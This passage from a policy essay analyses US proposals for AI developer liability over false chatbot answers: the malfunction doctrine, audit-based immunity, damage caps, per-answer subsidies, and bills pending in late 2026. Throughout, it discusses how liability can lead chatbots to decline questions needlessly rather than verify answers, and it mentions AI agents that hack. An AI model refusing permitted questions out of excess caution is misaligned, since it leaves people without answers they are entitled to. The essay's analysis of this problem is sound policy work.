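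Mark Walters lost on negligence partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help plaintiffs like him. A plaintiff who shows that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way could reach the jury, which could find the developer negligent without expert testimony. Courts already reason like this when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, since barrels rarely fall unless somebody was careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken care.

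Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction. The first is behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, and the second is behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. An invented quotation attributed to a real newspaper might meet the second definition if courts extended it to cover harm to reputation, but a plausible, mistaken diagnosis probably would not. The doctrine would therefore put most pressure on developers to prevent blatant errors, which are often the easiest to catch.

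Plaintiffs need this help because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. Many outside experts used to work for those companies, and may still own shares in them or depend on them for access to their models.

Some scholars object that plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness will do less to uncover it, so the public will learn less about how companies manage risk. Ramakrishnan replies that plaintiffs will still investigate, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. He cites the complaint filed by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. It alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some safety researchers. He also thinks it unfair to make a plaintiff with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits other people.

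The doctrine passes the test used here only if developers that checked their answers usually win. In the table's example, declining becomes more profitable than verifying once juries wrongly make careful developers pay for more than an eighth of the remaining harm. Courts could reduce this risk by letting developers rebut the inference with records of their checks.

Those records can also be used against the developer. Ramakrishnan warns that any form of liability discourages companies from investigating the harm they cause, and suggests extra damages for developers that made no reasonable effort to discover and disclose it. Suppose that keeping records of its errors raises a developer's chance of losing a $10,000 claim from 20% to 40%. Its expected cost rises from $2,000 to $4,000, which gives it a reason not to keep them. Doubling the damages for developers without records would make the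 two costs equal. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough for the most advanced systems, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before anybody is hurt.

He also suggests penalizing a developer that omitted a precaution used by a comparable rival, but only for catastrophic harm. If applied to false statements, this rule could spread good checks quickly, but it could also spread refusals, because the most cautious rival may be the one that answers the fewest questions.

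### A duty to correct after a complaint

Henderson and colleagues also suggest a notice-and-takedown system for persistent errors, like the one website owners follow in copyright disputes. This system fits chatbots imperfectly because a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there may be nothing to take down.

A duty to act on complaints does not favour verification over withdrawal if developers can satisfy it by blocking a name, since blocking is nearly always cheaper than correcting. Such a duty is also open to abuse. Henderson and colleagues cite research by Eugene Volokh on people who invented lawsuits and court judgments to persuade internet companies to remove information about them.

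Existing law may further favour withdrawal over verification. One part of Section 230 protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Henderson and colleagues would extend this protection so that a developer's efforts to remove false statements do not increase its liability. However, they doubt that courts would apply it to new text that the developer writes itself, so deleting a false statement could be legally safer than correcting it.

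A better rule would require the complainant to supply evidence and protect a developer that keeps a statement after confirming it against a reliable record. It could also treat a block as temporary while the developer investigates. The developer would then have a reason to find out who is right, although investigating would still cost more than a permanent block that nobody challenged.

### Protection in return for an audit

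Ball proposes giving developers protection from some lawsuits if they meet audited standards:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that set safety standards.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which audits it every year.
3. A certified developer is immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. It loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it stops meeting the standards.

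The immunity would probably not cover most false answers, because a patient who believes a wrong dose has not misused anything. A legislature would have to extend it to cover them. In the table, the extended immunity makes verification the best choice if the audit costs less than $60,000.

Developers might look for the most lenient auditor, much as a company selling bonds might look for a generous rating agency. Under Ball's proposal, the commission could revoke a negligent auditor's licence, which would end the protection of every developer that the auditor had certified. Careful developers would therefore avoid lax auditors. But the commission might hesitate to use a penalty that also punishes companies that did nothing wrong. Ball also suggests limiting auditors' ties to the industry.

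The other problem is that a person defamed by a certified chatbot would receive nothing unless the developer had behaved very badly. Ball offers a weaker version, in which certification creates only a presumption of reasonable care that the victim could rebut. The weaker version seems better for false statements because it keeps some pressure on the developer between audits, though the developer would pay more in legal fees.

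### Caps and exemptions

Ball credits damage caps and other reforms with making American tort law more predictable. Whether a cap encourages verification depends on what it limits. A cap on punitive damages can stop a developer from withdrawing a feature over a risk it can't control, without weakening its reason to verify, but a cap on compensation does weaken that reason. The developer of the feature in the table doesn't verify under any compensation cap. It leaves the answers unchecked if the cap is below a third of the harm, and declines most questions if the cap is higher. The developer of the $1.0m feature, however, verifies under any cap above 37.5% of the harm.

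An exemption for suppliers of general models would go further. Ball compares AI to electricity and telephone networks, whose owners are generally not liable when customers misuse them. If the owners were liable, they would have to pay for much of what goes wrong in society. The comparison is reasonable for misuse but weak for hallucinations, because the model itself produces the false statement, whereas a telephone network only transmits what callers say.

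Ramakrishnan takes a narrower position. If a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis, he doubts that the original developer should pay unless it had reason to expect carelessness. But he rejects the view that developers should never be liable for what others do with their models. The 1998 exemption for implant suppliers was similarly limited, since suppliers remained liable for their own defective materials. By analogy, a developer could remain liable for accusations that its model invents in ordinary use, while the operator pays for errors it introduced through outdated documents or careless retraining. A complete exemption would leave the developer with no legal reason to check anything, as in the table's first row.

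### Making silence cost something

All these rules favour silence, because people can sue over a false answer but rarely over a refusal to answer. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), which Henderson and colleagues cite, California's supreme court allowed a suit against school districts that had warmly recommended an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. The court added that the districts could have avoided liability by declining to comment. A developer could similarly conclude that it is safer for its system to decline to answer.

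Making developers liable for refusals would be difficult because it is hard to prove what harm a better answer would have prevented. Paying developers for correct answers is more promising. If a developer loses 9 for a wrong answer, raising what it earns for a right one from 1 to 3 lowers the confidence it needs before answering from 90% to 75%.

A general subsidy doesn't have this effect. Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil favour combining strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan objects that even a generously subsidized developer would suppress the particular answers that might bring a lawsuit. In the table's example, a flat subsidy of $0.15m under strict liability raises the profit from verifying to $0.05m, but declining most questions still earns more, at $0.19m. Paying for each correct answer works better. At a rate that would bring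 $0.20m a year for the full service, verifying earns $0.10m and declining earns about $0.08m. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could design such precise subsidies for so many uses.

A hospital or law firm could use a contract to favour verification over withdrawal, at least for its own purposes. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines AI systems negotiating how each developer and business customer share the risk, in return for protecting the developer from tort claims. A hospital could pay for correct answers, demand compensation for wrong ones and cancel if the system refused too often. One reader objected that injured outsiders have signed no contract. Ball allows for terms that compensate them, but the developer and the hospital would have little reason to be generous to people outside the negotiation.

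Published abstention rates would let customers and courts see when a system declines to answer needlessly, but only if the numbers of right and wrong answers were published too. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the system that declines whenever it is less than 90% confident and the one that verifies the middle group would both meet a standard of at most 5 wrong answers. If the standard also required at least 80 right answers, only the system that verifies would meet it. An auditor would have to keep the questions secret and change them often, or developers would train their systems to pass the test.

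A broader duty of truthfulness could cover errors that nobody would sue over. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?*, warn about "careless speech", their term for plausible and confident answers with subtle errors that gradually damage shared knowledge. They find only limited duties of truthfulness in European law, mostly for particular sectors, and propose a wider one for developers. A regulator would probably have to enforce much of this wider duty, because the harm is spread so thinly. The proposal draws on the duties of scientists, teachers and librarians, who are supposed to inform people as well as avoid mistakes. If lawmakers also included a duty to inform, a system that refused most questions would breach it.

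### Bills in December 2026

Congress does not seem to have passed any law on developers' liability for false answers. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Several proposals would expand liability, mainly for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). People defamed by a chatbot are third parties, but the draft focuses on harm done by agents, so it may not help them. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

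Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of the Republican party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

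Two earlier bills are closer to the problem of false answers. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems, including claims for defective design. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, as long as the developers publish technical information about those systems. That would move much of the liability to the surgeon in the earlier example, giving the surgeon good reason to check the system's answers but reducing the developer's incentive to improve them. Neither bill seems to have become law. A 2023 bill to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI lapsed when the previous Congress ended.

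Other proposals rely more on regulators. In September, senators were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If only the government could enforce the duty, a defamed person could not sue a developer for breaching it.

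Florida's attorney general wants a law that would impose fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). California and New York have already passed laws that require large developers to publish safety protocols, but these protocols cover severe risks such as cyberattacks, not ordinary false answers.

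Federal law could stop the states from going further. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft in June that would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the override would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models". Ordinary defamation and negligence law does not target AI, so lawsuits under it would probably continue. But the draft might override a state law that required developers to verify their models' answers.
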